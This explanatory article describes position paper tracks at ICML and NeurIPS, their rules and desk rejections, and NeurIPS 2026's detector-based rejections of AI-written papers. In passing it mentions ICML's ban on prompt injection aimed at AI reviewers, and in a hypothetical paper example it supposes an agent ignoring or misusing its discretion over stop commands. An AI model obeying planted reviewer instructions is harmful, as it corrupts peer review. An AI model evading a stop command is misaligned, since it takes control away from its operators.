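# Position paper tracks at machine learning conferences and their use for AI safety arguments

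## What position paper tracks are and how they began

A position paper track is a separate part of an academic conference that receives, reviews and publishes papers arguing for a view about what people in a field should do. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) opened one in 2024 and has run it every year since, and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) opened one in 2025. Both are among the most prestigious venues in machine learning, and most of what they publish is original research, such as new methods, theorems, experiments and datasets. Papers in the position tracks can appear in the same proceedings without a new result. People who work on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious unintended harm, had particular reason to care about these tracks because many of their field's founding arguments contain no experiment.

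### Publishing in machine learning

Most sciences give the most weight to journal articles, but in machine learning a paper at one of the large annual conferences usually counts for more than a paper in all but a few journals. For example, the 2027 reviewing rules of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of these conferences, count an author as a qualified reviewer after one accepted paper at any of 25 listed venues, only six of which are journals.

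Machine learning conferences handle papers in much the same way. The authors upload an anonymous paper of limited length (eight pages plus references and appendices at ICML 2024) to OpenReview, a website that manages the reviewing. The organisers may reject a paper without review if it breaks the rules, which is known as desk rejection. Otherwise it goes to double-blind review, in which the authors and reviewers cannot see each other's identities. The authors then respond to the reviews in a rebuttal. Next, the reviewers discuss the paper, and an area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of submissions, weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. In *ICML 2024*, their announcement as that year's programme committee, Kolter, Heller and colleagues set aside one week for rebuttals and another for discussion. If the paper is accepted, its authors present it as a talk or a poster,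 and it enters the proceedings, the conference's permanent published record.

A paper needs a result to get into the main track. For 2024, ICML required "novel results of significant interest to the machine learning community", which could be theoretical or empirical. Reviewers were to consider how objectively the authors had established the results and the results' potential impact. Someone who wanted to argue that the whole field was measuring the wrong thing had no clear way to meet that requirement without basing the argument on an experiment or a theorem.

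### What counts as a position paper

In its 2025 call for papers, ICML defined a position paper as one that argues for a view about what people ought to do next, unlike a research paper, which reports advances already made. ICML kept that wording in 2026, and NeurIPS uses nearly the same definition. Reviewers judge the paper mainly on its argument and need not agree with its conclusion.

Suppose a research paper shows that language models score well on a benchmark because the test questions leaked into their training data. A position paper might then argue that conferences should stop accepting results on that benchmark, citing the first paper as its main evidence. It might also include an experiment of its own. In its 2026 call, NeurIPS accepts reasoning, experiments, synthesis of the literature and methods from other disciplines as support for a position. A paper that argues only for its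 authors' own method does not qualify. ICML gives the example of a paper whose message is that "everyone should use my new and better learning algorithm", and sends such papers to the main track.

Surveys don't count as position papers, because a survey organises what others have found and need not recommend anything. NeurIPS explicitly excluded literature reviews from its position paper track in 2026.

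Position papers are harder to distinguish from opinion essays, since both take a side. In 2026, ICML added a requirement that a position be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives", and the organisers discourage papers that promote unsupported opinion. No observation can directly refute a recommendation, so "falsifiable" fits the factual premises behind a recommendation better than the recommendation itself. For example, if a paper argues that labs should drop a safety test because models can recognise it, someone can check whether they do.

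Workshop papers differ from position papers more in status than in content. Workshops are small meetings attached to a conference, and ICLR's *Call for Workshops* describes them as an informal venue for work in progress and future directions. Most publish no proceedings, so ICML lets authors submit a workshop paper to the main conference afterwards. An accepted position paper is a final publication and appears in the same proceedings as the research papers.

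The term "position paper" has a looser meaning elsewhere in computing. SafeComp's *Call for Position Papers*, for a 2026 conference on safety-critical computer systems, covers short pieces that present new ideas, unfinished work or opinion, with a late deadline and a slot for early feedback. A progress report would fit there but not at ICML.

### Earlier formats

Computer scientists could publish argued papers before 2024, though on different terms. The best-known format in AI is the Blue Sky Ideas track. The Computing Community Consortium, an American body that promotes long-range computing research, sponsored these tracks at various conferences. *Blue Sky Ideas Track Held at AAAI-15* (Wright, 2015) describes the one at the January 2015 meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The organisers wanted visions that would direct researchers to new problems,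 applications or methods, and the consortium paid travel awards for three winning papers. One of the three, by Xiaojin Zhu, proposed "machine teaching" as the inverse of machine learning and a way towards better education.

These papers made recommendations, so they overlap with position papers. But a typical Blue Sky paper proposes a new line of work that meets little opposition, and it seldom has to argue that colleagues are doing something wrong.

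AAAI still runs the format, now inside a track for senior researchers. For its January 2026 conference, AAAI (2025) invited "blue sky" talks about new directions, "summary" talks about mature areas and "bridge" talks about joining two research communities. Each talk came with a paper of two to six pages in the proceedings. Applicants had to send a CV, and the organisers expected them to be well past their doctorate, with an international reputation and a substantial publication record, although they allowed exceptions. Submissions carried their authors' names. A doctoral student with a good argument and no reputation would have struggled to get in. The ICML track departed furthest from earlier formats on this point, because its reviewers do not know who wrote the papers they are reading.

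### ICML starts a track

The ICML 2024 programme committee (Zico Kolter, Katherine Heller, Adrian Weller and Nuria Oliver) decided to start a position paper track. In their announcement they explained, without giving examples, that as machine learning had grown, "many of the most important discussions are happening outside of traditional technical papers". They wanted the conference to host some of that discussion through papers that advocate a viewpoint or bring a neglected perspective to more people's attention. They promised to review these papers within the normal process but under separate criteria.

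Kiri Wagstaff, the track's first chair, sent the *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* (Wagstaff, 2023) to a machine learning mailing list on 20 December 2023, six weeks before the deadline. Wagstaff asked for papers that would "stimulate (productive, civil) discussion" on timely topics. Authors could argue for or against a research priority, issue a call to action, state a value, or complain about ICML's procedures. The usual standards of scholarship still applied, including evidence, background and citation. In January Wagstaff followed up with six review criteria: position, support, significance, discussion potential, communication quality and context.

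In 2024 a paper could simply raise a perspective that deserved attention, but the requirements have grown each year since. Wagstaff stayed on for the second year with a co-chair, Jerry Zhu. In 2025 the organisers made every author include an Alternative Views section, which states and answers credible opposing positions. In 2026 they added the condition about falsifiable claims and began to judge whether a paper sets out who should take which steps.

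### NeurIPS and other conferences

NeurIPS at first followed ICML closely. Its 2025 call used ICML's definition almost word for word and pointed authors to the ICML 2024 papers for examples. The stated motive was a little different. The ICML committee had worried about discussion going on elsewhere, while Engelhardt and Rudin (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, pointed to the spread of the field's methods into high-stakes settings. They saw the track as one way to keep researchers engaged with how those methods affect the wider world, and the call invited papers on "positive or destructive ends in government, military, medicine, public policy, or law".

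Engelhardt and Gorman (2025), in *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, praised the "amazing work" of Wagstaff's team but also hoped to make the two tracks "distinct and unique". In the first year, the tracks differed mostly in procedure. The NeurIPS chairs replaced the rebuttal with a survey of authors and accepted only 40 papers so that each could get more publicity. NeurIPS (2025) called the year a pilot and acknowledged complaints about exclusivity and delays.

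Much of that changed in the second year. NeurIPS (2026) brought back discussion between authors and reviewers, drew reviewers from a pool shared with the other tracks, and moved the timetable and acceptance decisions closer to those of the other tracks. These changes made the NeurIPS track's procedures more like ICML's.

The 2026 organisers changed the criteria to put more emphasis on how well authors argue a position and less on whether it will prompt discussion, which remains one of ICML's listed criteria. They also asked for more technical topics, after complaints of a bias against such topics. Their sample positions include "Bayesian learning is crucial for LLMs" and "Deployment of agentic AI is hurting society". Authors must now explain in up to 250 words why their paper belongs in this track rather than another. The organisers plan to use these statements to refine the criteria, since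 they consider standards for position papers to be "still forming".

The International Joint Conference on Neural Networks (IJCNN), which is smaller than NeurIPS, introduced a position paper track for its 2025 conference at about the same time as NeurIPS did. IJCNN's *Call for Position Papers* listed six criteria under the same headings that Wagstaff had used. The organisers would move a paper that looked like research to a research track, whereas NeurIPS allows no switching.

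Not every leading conference has a position paper track. ICLR's 2027 call for papers describes no such track, and its author guidelines for that year do not mention position papers. ICLR lists "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy" among its subject areas, so it welcomes submissions on these topics, but under the same rules as all other papers.

None of the three technical tracks at AAAI's February 2027 conference is for position papers. They are the main track, one on AI for social impact and one on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The main track does accept "critical" contributions, which AAAI describes as principled arguments that draw attention to a problematic choice of goals, assumptions or approaches. Some position papers would meet that description, but AAAI would score them like every other paper, for novelty and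 for the soundness of their claims.

In its call for the alignment track, AAAI (2026) aimed to give alignment questions the same standing as research into AI capabilities. Reviewers look for a new method or analysis, a high-quality evaluation, and a rigorous study, dataset, benchmark or tool that others can build on. A paper that only argues could do well on the first criterion but would probably struggle with the others.

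### Why AI safety had a stake

Early writers on AI safety were mostly reasoning about machines that did not exist. They asked what a very capable system would do if its designers specified its goal slightly wrongly, or whether it would let people switch it off. They could not test their answers by experiment, so their work consisted of definitions, thought experiments and chains of argument. Much of it was a poor fit for a conference's main track, which asked for novel results. Small institutes issued reports instead, and a great deal appeared only as posts on forums such as LessWrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the most influential early papers, came out in 2016 as a preprint, a paper posted online by its authors without peer review. Blog posts still matter enough that *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers them alongside papers.

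A forum post can attract detailed criticism, often faster than a conference provides it. But the critics tend to be people who already read the forum, and machine learning researchers who don't read it can ignore the argument without consequence. Safety researchers have noticed that conferences carry more academic standing. When ICML 2024 hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, the Alignment Forum announcement, *mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at icml 2024*, described it as a sign that the subject was "gaining legitimacy as an academic field". The workshop also welcomed position pieces.

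The first ICML position track seemed to invite AI safety arguments. Wagstaff's suggested topics included "Concerns of the AI ethics community or the AI/AGI safety community" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most intellectual work). ICML's 2025 and 2026 lists omit this line and instead include the regulation of machine learning. The change probably means little, because all the lists are suggestions and the organisers say that other topics are welcome.

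Acceptance to one of these tracks has since become more valuable because of a change at arXiv, the server where most machine learning preprints appear. On 31 October 2025, arXiv's moderators announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that the computer science section would consider position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. Researchers can still post research papers as preprints on the day they submit them. Anyone who submitted a position paper to NeurIPS in 2026 had to wait from the deadline on 6 May until the decisions on 24 September to post it in that section, and if it was rejected, until another venue accepted it.

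## Entry rules and desk rejection

A position paper first has to satisfy the conference's ordinary rules, including those on page length, anonymity and conduct. In 2026, ICML did not let authors advertise a paper as an ICML submission during review, even if they had posted it as a preprint. It also banned prompt injection, which means planting text in a paper to manipulate an AI system that a reviewer might consult.

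ICML's 2026 programme chairs also worried about authors submitting many small variations on one theme. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, tells authors to cite and discuss their own related submissions. If a paper fails to do this, the organisers may reject every paper that any of its authors submitted that year.

The position tracks add their own rules, most of which make authors state plainly what they are arguing.

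### What the paper must contain

In its 2025 call, ICML said that a paper's title should state its position after the word "Position:". The abstract also had to state the position, for example in a sentence beginning "This position paper argues that", and the introduction had to repeat it in bold. ICML also required an Alternative Views section.

Both conferences illustrate the title rule with the same four invented examples. "Quantum Atelic Learning Methods Should Employ Psychic Insights" and "Stop Research on Psychic Properties of Machine Learning" are acceptable because they state a position. "Psychic Quantum Atelic Learning" and "A Perspective on Psychic Quantum Atelic Learning" are not.

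ICML's four example titles are about a nonsense subject, so authors can learn only from their form. The two acceptable titles each tell someone to do something. The other two only name a topic, and adding "A Perspective on" doesn't turn a topic into a claim. All four start with "Position:", but according to the 2025 NeurIPS FAQ, authors there don't need a prefix.

Published papers state their positions in slightly different ways. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) put their recommendation in the title of an ICML 2026 paper, "Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents". Open-ended agents keep producing new behaviour without a fixed goal. The abstract contains the standard sentence, and the introduction restates the position in a separate passage. Ball and Hackemann (2026) chose a factual claim for their title, "Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally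 Building a Censor's Toolkit". In the abstract, they recommend that alignment researchers plan for people misusing their methods to censor and manipulate. Their paper won ICML's 2026 award for position papers, so a title evidently doesn't need to contain the word "should".

On 28 January 2025, two days before the deadline, ICML clarified that the Alternative Views section had to be in the main body. Authors therefore have to discuss objections within their eight pages rather than in an appendix, where readers could easily miss them.

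Yang, Li and Liu (2026) give an example of a serious alternative views section in *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*. They argue that the tracks should ask for more papers proposing new research directions, since most of the 2025 papers criticised existing practice. One alternative view they discuss is that criticism has to come first, because researchers need to see what is failing before they can replace it. They accept part of this view but explain why they doubt that new directions will follow without encouragement.

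NeurIPS has never required a section on opposing views. In its 2025 call, it told authors to include one "if appropriate", and in 2026 it only encouraged them to consider how opponents might respond. Some authors include one anyway. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, written by Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues for the 2026 track, gives a whole section to five objections. It also follows the other rules closely, and the bolded statement in its introduction repeats the title word for word.

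The table compares ICML's 2025 rules with the 2026 rules of ICML and NeurIPS.

| | ICML 2025 | ICML 2026 | NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | 8 pages | 8 pages | 9 pages |
| Title | States the position, starts with "Position:" | Same | States the position, no prefix needed |
| Position in the abstract | Required | Advised | Required |
| Position in bold in the introduction | Required | Advised | Required |
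| Alternative Views section | Required, in the main body | Required, in the main body | Optional |
| Call to Action section | No rule | Encouraged | No rule |
| Rationale for choosing the track | None | None | Up to 250 words |
| Papers turned away | New research that advocates no position | Technical research that advocates no "real position" | Literature reviews and papers that clearly fit another track |

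### What ICML changed in 2026

ICML relaxed some of its format rules in 2026. The sentence in the abstract and the bold statement became "helpful tips", and the organisers waived more of the paperwork that research papers need. For example, authors no longer had to supply a lay summary, because ICML expects the position paper itself to be accessible to the public.

ICML now encourages authors to include a Call to Action section, in which they set out plausible steps and say who should take them. The section is optional, but "Call to Action" is also one of the eight review criteria, so authors who omit it would still need to name the steps elsewhere in the paper. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) lists practical calls to action among the reasons for choosing the two best position papers.

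The other addition required positions to be non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable. This rules out claims that nobody would dispute, such as "AI systems should be safe". It also supports the Alternative Views rule, since an author who can't find a credible opponent probably has no position worth arguing.

It's less clear what "falsifiable" adds. The condition appears in the opening text of the call, but not in the list of requirements or the eight review criteria. Authors don't have to say what would prove them wrong. Yang and colleagues found such a statement in only one of 191 position papers from 2025, before the condition existed. They propose that every paper include a sentence naming an observation or experiment that would undermine its central claim. If the sentence were missing or vague, the organisers would ask for a revision but would not reject the paper.

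ICML does not seem to enforce the title rule strictly. Its *2026 position papers* include "Position: Spatial Fairness: Foundations, Pitfalls, and a Path Forward", which names a topic much like the bad examples in the calls do. The abstract does state a position, that researchers urgently need to consider unfairness linked to location.

### The NeurIPS 2025 desk rejections

Engelhardt and Gorman, who chaired the 2025 NeurIPS position paper track, desk-rejected 140 of 657 submissions (21%). A poor title could be enough for rejection. They and their assistants screened every paper without AI, sometimes with three people reading the same one, and then checked all the rejected papers again.

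The organisers rejected papers that were wrongly formatted, had titles that did not reflect the argument, or made an argument they had trouble understanding. Unlike formatting errors, difficulty in understanding an argument depends partly on the reader. The two passes guarded against careless decisions but gave less protection to specialised arguments that none of the organisers had the background to follow. Engelhardt and Gorman acknowledged that the criteria for position papers were more subjective than the community was used to, and considered setting up a public appeals process.

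The chairs also turned away what they called "semi-technical papers". Each of these presented its own technique, either new or already published, and argued from benchmark results that the community should use it for a wide range of problems. The title of such a paper could easily pass the title rule, but whether anyone should follow its recommendation depends on whether the technique works as well as claimed, and the chairs thought technical reviewers were better placed to judge that. NeurIPS had made the same distinction in its 2025 call, which invited arguments about a research direction, "not a particular algorithm or solution".

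The chairs said that these papers belonged in the technical track or perhaps a workshop. But the technical track had already closed for that year. According to the NeurIPS FAQ, the technical track's deadline was 15 May, a week before the position paper deadline, so an author who had chosen the wrong track had to wait for another conference.

Most rejected authors received only a few notes of explanation. Engelhardt and Gorman apologised for this and wrote to them individually. They upheld most of the rejections but sent a few papers on to review after "pretty intense" internal debate. NeurIPS later counted 496 papers remaining for full consideration after desk rejections and withdrawals.

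These rejections contributed to the complaints about a bias against technical topics. The 2026 NeurIPS organisers attributed part of the imbalance to the number of papers that amounted to "our method is superior", and accepted that the reviewers' expertise might also have been skewed. In 2026 the chairs also began desk-rejecting papers under a new rule against AI-written text, and NeurIPS (2026) announced 178 such rejections.

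### Where NeurIPS draws the line in 2026

After the first year, NeurIPS concluded that authors needed much clearer guidance, with examples. Its 2026 call is more specific about what a position paper is. A reader should be able to summarise the central claim in fewer than three sentences. Authors must show why the topic matters to at least part of the NeurIPS community and can't assume readers already know the subject. Claims about machine learning systems must be based on technical research, and NeurIPS warns that an urgent topic does not excuse a weak argument. The warning is relevant to papers about catastrophic risk, whose authors may feel that the stakes alone justify the paper.

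The call also says that the organisers may reject a paper that clearly meets the criteria of another track. Authors explain why their paper belongs in the position track in the 250-word rationale, which goes in the submission form, not in the paper. They had only one chance to choose the right track in 2026, because all tracks had the same deadline and NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* rules out switching between them. Authors who send the same paper to two tracks risk desk rejection from both.

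To help authors choose, NeurIPS (2026) published a guide with examples for each track, including three position papers that come close to being something else:

- "Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI" draws together so much existing work that it resembles a review. It counts as a position paper because its authors argue for where the field should go.
- "Graph Learning Will Lose Relevance Due To Poor Benchmarks" analyses specific benchmarks, as a paper in the Evaluations & Datasets track would, but its authors use the analysis to criticise the practices of a whole field.
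- "Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference" is close to a main-track paper. Its main contribution is a view about how to think about cause and effect, and its authors do not offer a new algorithm.

All three contain a good deal of technical material, so a technical paper can still qualify. NeurIPS looks at what its main contribution is.

Some papers are still hard to classify. Lele Cao's "Position: Profiling Game Worlds by Transition Complexity", accepted at ICML in 2026, proposes metrics for how hard a game environment is to predict and calls for papers in the area to report them. Because Cao is promoting metrics of Cao's own invention, this sounds like a semi-technical paper. But a reporting standard is only useful if many people adopt it, so there is more reason to argue for it in public than for a better algorithm, which individuals can adopt on their own.

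### One idea under four titles

Suppose a researcher believes that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, should stop whenever its operator tells it to. The researcher could turn this idea into at least four papers, all invented for this example.

| Title | Eligible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "StopTrain: Teaching AI Agents to Halt on Command" | No | It presents a new method, which belongs in the main track |
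| "Interrupting AI Agents: A Survey" | No | It reports what others have found and recommends nothing |
| "Position: A Perspective on Interrupting AI Agents" | Not as it stands | It names a topic and makes no claim about it |
| "Position: AI Agents Should Stop on Command Even If Stopping Does Damage" | Yes | It says what should happen, and reasonable people disagree |

Retitling the StopTrain paper "Position: All Developers Should Use StopTrain" would not help, because the evidence would still be StopTrain's benchmark scores. A researcher can check for this problem by asking whether the recommendation would still hold if somebody else published a better method next month, and "Use StopTrain" would not. If the method were promising but too ambitious to validate in one paper, the researcher could try the main track's new "Concept & Feasibility" category, which NeurIPS created for highly original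 ideas of that kind.

The survey could become a position paper if the researcher used the literature to defend a conclusion, such as that most current work on interruption tests agents under unrealistically easy conditions. The "Perspective" paper may only need a new title that states its claim. If its author can't think of such a title, the paper probably doesn't make a claim.

The last title is eligible because it takes a side on a hard case. An agent that halts halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system could leave them unusable. Someone could reasonably argue that it should first reach a safe stopping point, and the researcher would answer that argument under Alternative Views. The researcher could reply that an agent allowed to decide when stopping is safe will sometimes misuse that freedom to carry on. Others could test that premise on existing agents, which partly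 meets ICML's demand for falsifiability. In the Call to Action, the researcher might ask developers to test how agents respond to stop commands when stopping would do damage, and to publish the results before release.

At NeurIPS, the researcher could drop the prefix but would have to write the rationale. That rationale could be that experiments can measure how often agents ignore a stop command and how much damage stopping does, but deciding which of the two risks developers should accept still requires an argument.

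## The rule against AI-written papers and its enforcement

In 2026 NeurIPS also began rejecting position papers for breaking its rule on writing with AI. Its call required that each paper be "substantially written by human authors". Authors could use AI in their research, but in the text only for copy-editing and similarly minor changes. On submission they had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. Reviewers had to promise not to write their reviews with AI. The main programme had a different policy, and NeurIPS made authors responsible for knowing which one applied to them.

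The track's chairs, Alex Lu, Seth Lazar and David Rugamer, gave their reasons when they announced the first rejections on the NeurIPS blog. They argued that generated prose is often slick but can differ from what its authors meant, and that authors who submit it leave reviewers to check whether it does. Even if the text is sound, it may be unclear who deserves the credit. The chairs accepted that a careful author could use AI only to rephrase their own ideas and verify every line. But reviewers can't tell that author's paper from a careless one, and the chairs saw too many suspicious submissions to rely on authors' declarations.

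### Why position papers are more exposed

A position paper usually has little besides its text, so if a chatbot changes a claim while writing it, a reviewer has nothing to compare the new wording with. For example, a chatbot might turn "labs should publish these tests" into "governments should make labs publish these tests", which is a different position. An experimental paper also has code, data or a trained model. If an AI system describes these badly, a reviewer can still compare the description with the paper's tables, and the result may still hold.

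Position papers are also easier to generate than experimental papers. A chatbot can write a complete position paper from a single sentence, but until recently an author had to run an experiment before writing an experimental paper. This difference is shrinking because coding agents can now run experiments and write them up.

The chairs believed that heavy use of AI to write argumentative papers does little for the research community. This view is least convincing in the case of researchers who write in a second language, because they have the most to gain from help with prose, and a position paper depends on prose more than other papers do.

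### How Pangram scores a paper

To find papers that broke the rule, the chairs used version 3.3.2 of Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It scores a paper in three steps:

1. Pangram divides the text into windows, by default of about 250 to 350 words.
2. It estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text, and flags the window if the probability is above 0.75.
3. The paper's score is the percentage of its windows that Pangram has flagged.

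For example, a 6,000-word paper would have about 20 windows and would score 85% if Pangram flagged 17 of them. A paper could score 100% even if a person wrote part of each window.

In the first Pangram run, 273 of 969 submissions (28.2%) scored 100%. The chairs found this surprisingly high and ran Pangram on papers from other venues. These included FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency whose papers often resemble position papers, and the NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets, which they sampled.

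| Papers | Number | Scored 50% or more | Scored 90% or more | Scored 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT 2022 | 159 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

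(The chairs gave the 2026 total as both 969 and 971, which makes no practical difference.)

The FAccT 2022 papers came out before ChatGPT, so any flagged paper there would almost certainly be a false positive. Scores in both NeurIPS tracks rose steeply within a year, which suggests that researchers in general were writing more with AI. But position papers scored far higher than datasets papers in both years, even though in 2026 only position-track authors had promised to write the text themselves.

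Pangram found much less AI text at ICLR 2026, where 9% of submissions had more than 50% AI content. Most ICLR papers are experimental or theoretical, but they were also submitted several months before the NeurIPS deadline, and ICLR had already removed some fully generated papers.

### How the chairs tested it

Pangram might flag a 300-word window because of one generated paragraph. The chairs therefore tried windows of about 100 and 50 words, first on ten "position papers" that they had ChatGPT write. With the default windows, all ten scored 100%. With 100-word windows they averaged 91%, and seven reached 90%. With 50-word windows they averaged 62%, and none reached 90%.

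The chairs chose 100-word windows, which cut the share of real submissions scoring at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%. This choice was lenient, since a 90% threshold would have missed three of the ten fully generated papers.

They also tested twelve ways of using AI by having OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alter a random 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT 2022 papers. The clearly permissible uses were proofreading and light copy-editing. The borderline uses included heavy copy-editing and translation, and the clearly forbidden ones included writing a passage from a one-sentence plan. Pangram flagged none of the passages edited in permissible ways, but it flagged the forbidden uses. It also never flagged a passage in which the model had written the last 20% or less.

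Ten passages are too few to establish a low error rate. Even if Pangram wrongly flagged one copy-edited passage in five, it would have an 11% chance of flagging none of the ten. The chairs acknowledged the small sample but still concluded that papers with very high scores had probably broken the rule.

### From scores to rejections

The chairs combined the scores with other evidence, including what authors had declared about their use of AI.

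| Outcome | Score | Further condition | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 90% or more | None | 77 |
| Rejected | 80% or more | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them scoring this high, or had another desk rejection | 79 |
| Rejected | 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or declared nothing | 22 |
| Asked for evidence | 80% to 90% | None | 123 |

The first three rows add up to 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions, and their authors had no ordinary right of appeal. The 123 papers in the last row were another 12.7%.

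The chairs' figures for papers scoring at least 90% are hard to reconcile. They give a share of 12.7%, which is about 123 papers, but the first row of the table has only 77. Both numbers could be right if the other 46 papers met one of the further conditions and the chairs counted them in the second or third row, neither of which has an upper limit on scores. One of the numbers could also be wrong. The 123 papers whose authors had to send evidence are a different group, because they all scored below 90%.

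With the 100-word windows, Pangram flagged at least half of the text in each of about 600 submissions (62.3%). The chairs took action against 301, so around 300 of these papers passed the screening. If the chairs applied their thresholds as published, every paper in this group came with a declaration of some AI use.

Authors asked for evidence had until 15 June 2026 to share an online copy of the paper with its version history. They had to identify a version from before they used AI, one from just after the AI's largest edits, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI edits had added no new substance and that people had checked the text afterwards. The chairs were willing to consider equivalent evidence, which mattered for anyone whose writing program kept no history. NeurIPS does not appear to have published how many of the 123 succeeded.

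### How many rejections were mistaken

The chairs cited audits that put Pangram's false-positive rate, the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags, below 0.1%. If all 969 papers had complied with the rule, a rate of 0.1% would have produced about one wrongful flag, and a rate of 1% about ten. Since many papers had not complied, the real numbers would be somewhat lower. Even with ten mistakes, about 95% of the 178 rejections would be correct.

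Researchers have proposed that institutions set the highest false-positive rate they will tolerate, such as 0.5%, before they choose a detector, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. For this track, a 0.5% limit would have meant accepting up to five wrongful flags.

Independent tests support the low false positive rate for text written without AI help. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran the version of Pangram that NeurIPS used on 5,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. It flagged one (0.02%, with a 95% confidence interval up to 0.11%). In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a later version flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period.

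In *Pangram is not an oracle*, the computational linguist Emily Bender (2026) warns against reading too much into such results. A detector that called every text human would have no false positives, so a low false positive rate means little unless the detector also catches AI text. Bender is especially suspicious of perfect scores, which can arise when the test material was also in the training data. Old published abstracts are an obvious source of human writing for training a detector, so Pangram may do better on them than on new manuscripts.

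A larger problem for NeurIPS is that these tests used unedited human writing, while its rule allowed copy-editing by AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii et al., 2026) tested how often a slightly earlier version, Pangram 3.2, flags human writing that AI has polished, using 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but flagged 64% of them after Google's Gemini 3 Flash had refined them. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, it flagged 80% of the refined versions.

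These results don't directly contradict the chairs' own test. Karr and colleagues told the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, so its edits were probably closer to heavy copy-editing, which the chairs called borderline, than to light copy-editing. An author who put every section through a similar prompt could easily score above 90% even if the argument was entirely their own.

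It is unknown how many authors polished their whole papers in a way the chairs would have allowed, but that number could matter far more than the 0.1% rate. If 200 authors had done so and 10% of their papers had crossed the threshold for rejection, 20 papers would have been wrongly rejected, compared with at most one unedited paper.

*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that the documentation for Pangram 4.1, a later version of the detector, lists AI translations and reference sections as outside the detector's scope and warns of errors when software extracts text from PDF files. The NeurIPS chairs did not say whether they had removed the reference lists, which can take up several pages of a position paper.

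### The critics' case

A rejected author, posting on Reddit as Asleep-Requirement13, complained that NeurIPS had used an uncalibrated detector. According to *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*, a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, the author ran Pangram on papers by the track's chairs and got scores between 24% and 69%. The author meant to show that a score doesn't establish who wrote a text, and did not accuse the chairs of using AI.

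None of those scores reaches 80%, so the chairs' papers would not have been rejected on score alone. But a score of 69% would have been enough for rejection if the authors had declared that they used no AI. The comparison also depends on window size, since the default windows produce much higher scores than the 100-word windows NeurIPS used for its decisions.

The essayist Freddie deBoer (2026), in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, gives an example of how dividing a text can change Pangram's rating. Pangram rated a passage of about 300 words from one of deBoer's essays as 100% AI-written, but rated the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that passage, as 100% human. DeBoer says that no AI was involved. This is one anecdote, and a paper was rejected only if Pangram flagged most of its windows, which protects authors against scattered errors like this one. It gives less protection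 to an author whose ordinary style Pangram misclassifies as AI text, because the same error would recur from window to window.

The chairs also had no independent knowledge of how the authors had written any of the 178 papers. They relied on Pangram after testing it on texts whose origin they knew. The authors' declarations could have served as a check, but the chairs used them in a partly circular way.

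Suppose Pangram gives papers by two different authors a score of 60%. One author admits to using AI for copy-editing, and the paper goes to review. The other truthfully says they wrote every word, and the chairs reject the paper without appeal. The chairs treated such denials as evidence of dishonesty, but a denial is dishonest only if Pangram is right about the text. The rule on authors with another desk rejection has a similar flaw. If Pangram misclassifies an author's writing in one paper, it will probably do the same in the next, so the second score adds little evidence.

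Few people were probably in the second author's position, since none of the 159 FAccT 2022 papers scored as high as 50%, even with the less forgiving default windows. Only 22 papers fell under the rule about declarations. But anyone in the second author's position had no ordinary way to prove it, while authors who had admitted to using AI and scored between 80% and 90% could usually send evidence.

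This makes the lack of an appeal the strongest complaint. A year earlier, Engelhardt and Gorman had considered a public appeals process for their desk rejections, which did not rest on a detector. The 2026 chairs argued that authors who use AI heavily should bear the burden of proof because the community doesn't have the capacity to investigate every case. That is a good reason to make authors supply the evidence, but not to refuse it when they have it. Letting all 178 send a version history would have added at most 178 files to read, and probably far fewer, since authors who had broken the rule would have had little to send.

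ICML was more cautious than NeurIPS when it enforced a rule against AI use by reviewers. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the organisers caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models but used them anyway. The organisers avoided generic AI-text detectors, and a person verified every case. ICML's rule was easier to apply, though, because these reviewers could not use language models at all, whereas NeurIPS had to decide how much AI editing was too much.

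Detection also misses people who hide their use of AI. Karr and colleagues ran their AI-written abstracts through a "humaniser", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors, and Pangram then missed more than 96% of them. New models cause a similar problem. Nakajima and Mizuno found that Pangram missed most abstracts rewritten by Muse-Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026. The release came too late to affect the 2026 submissions, but if NeurIPS repeats the screening, it will need to test the detector again each year. Otherwise the rule will be enforced mainly against authors who use models the detector recognises and don't hide their use of AI.

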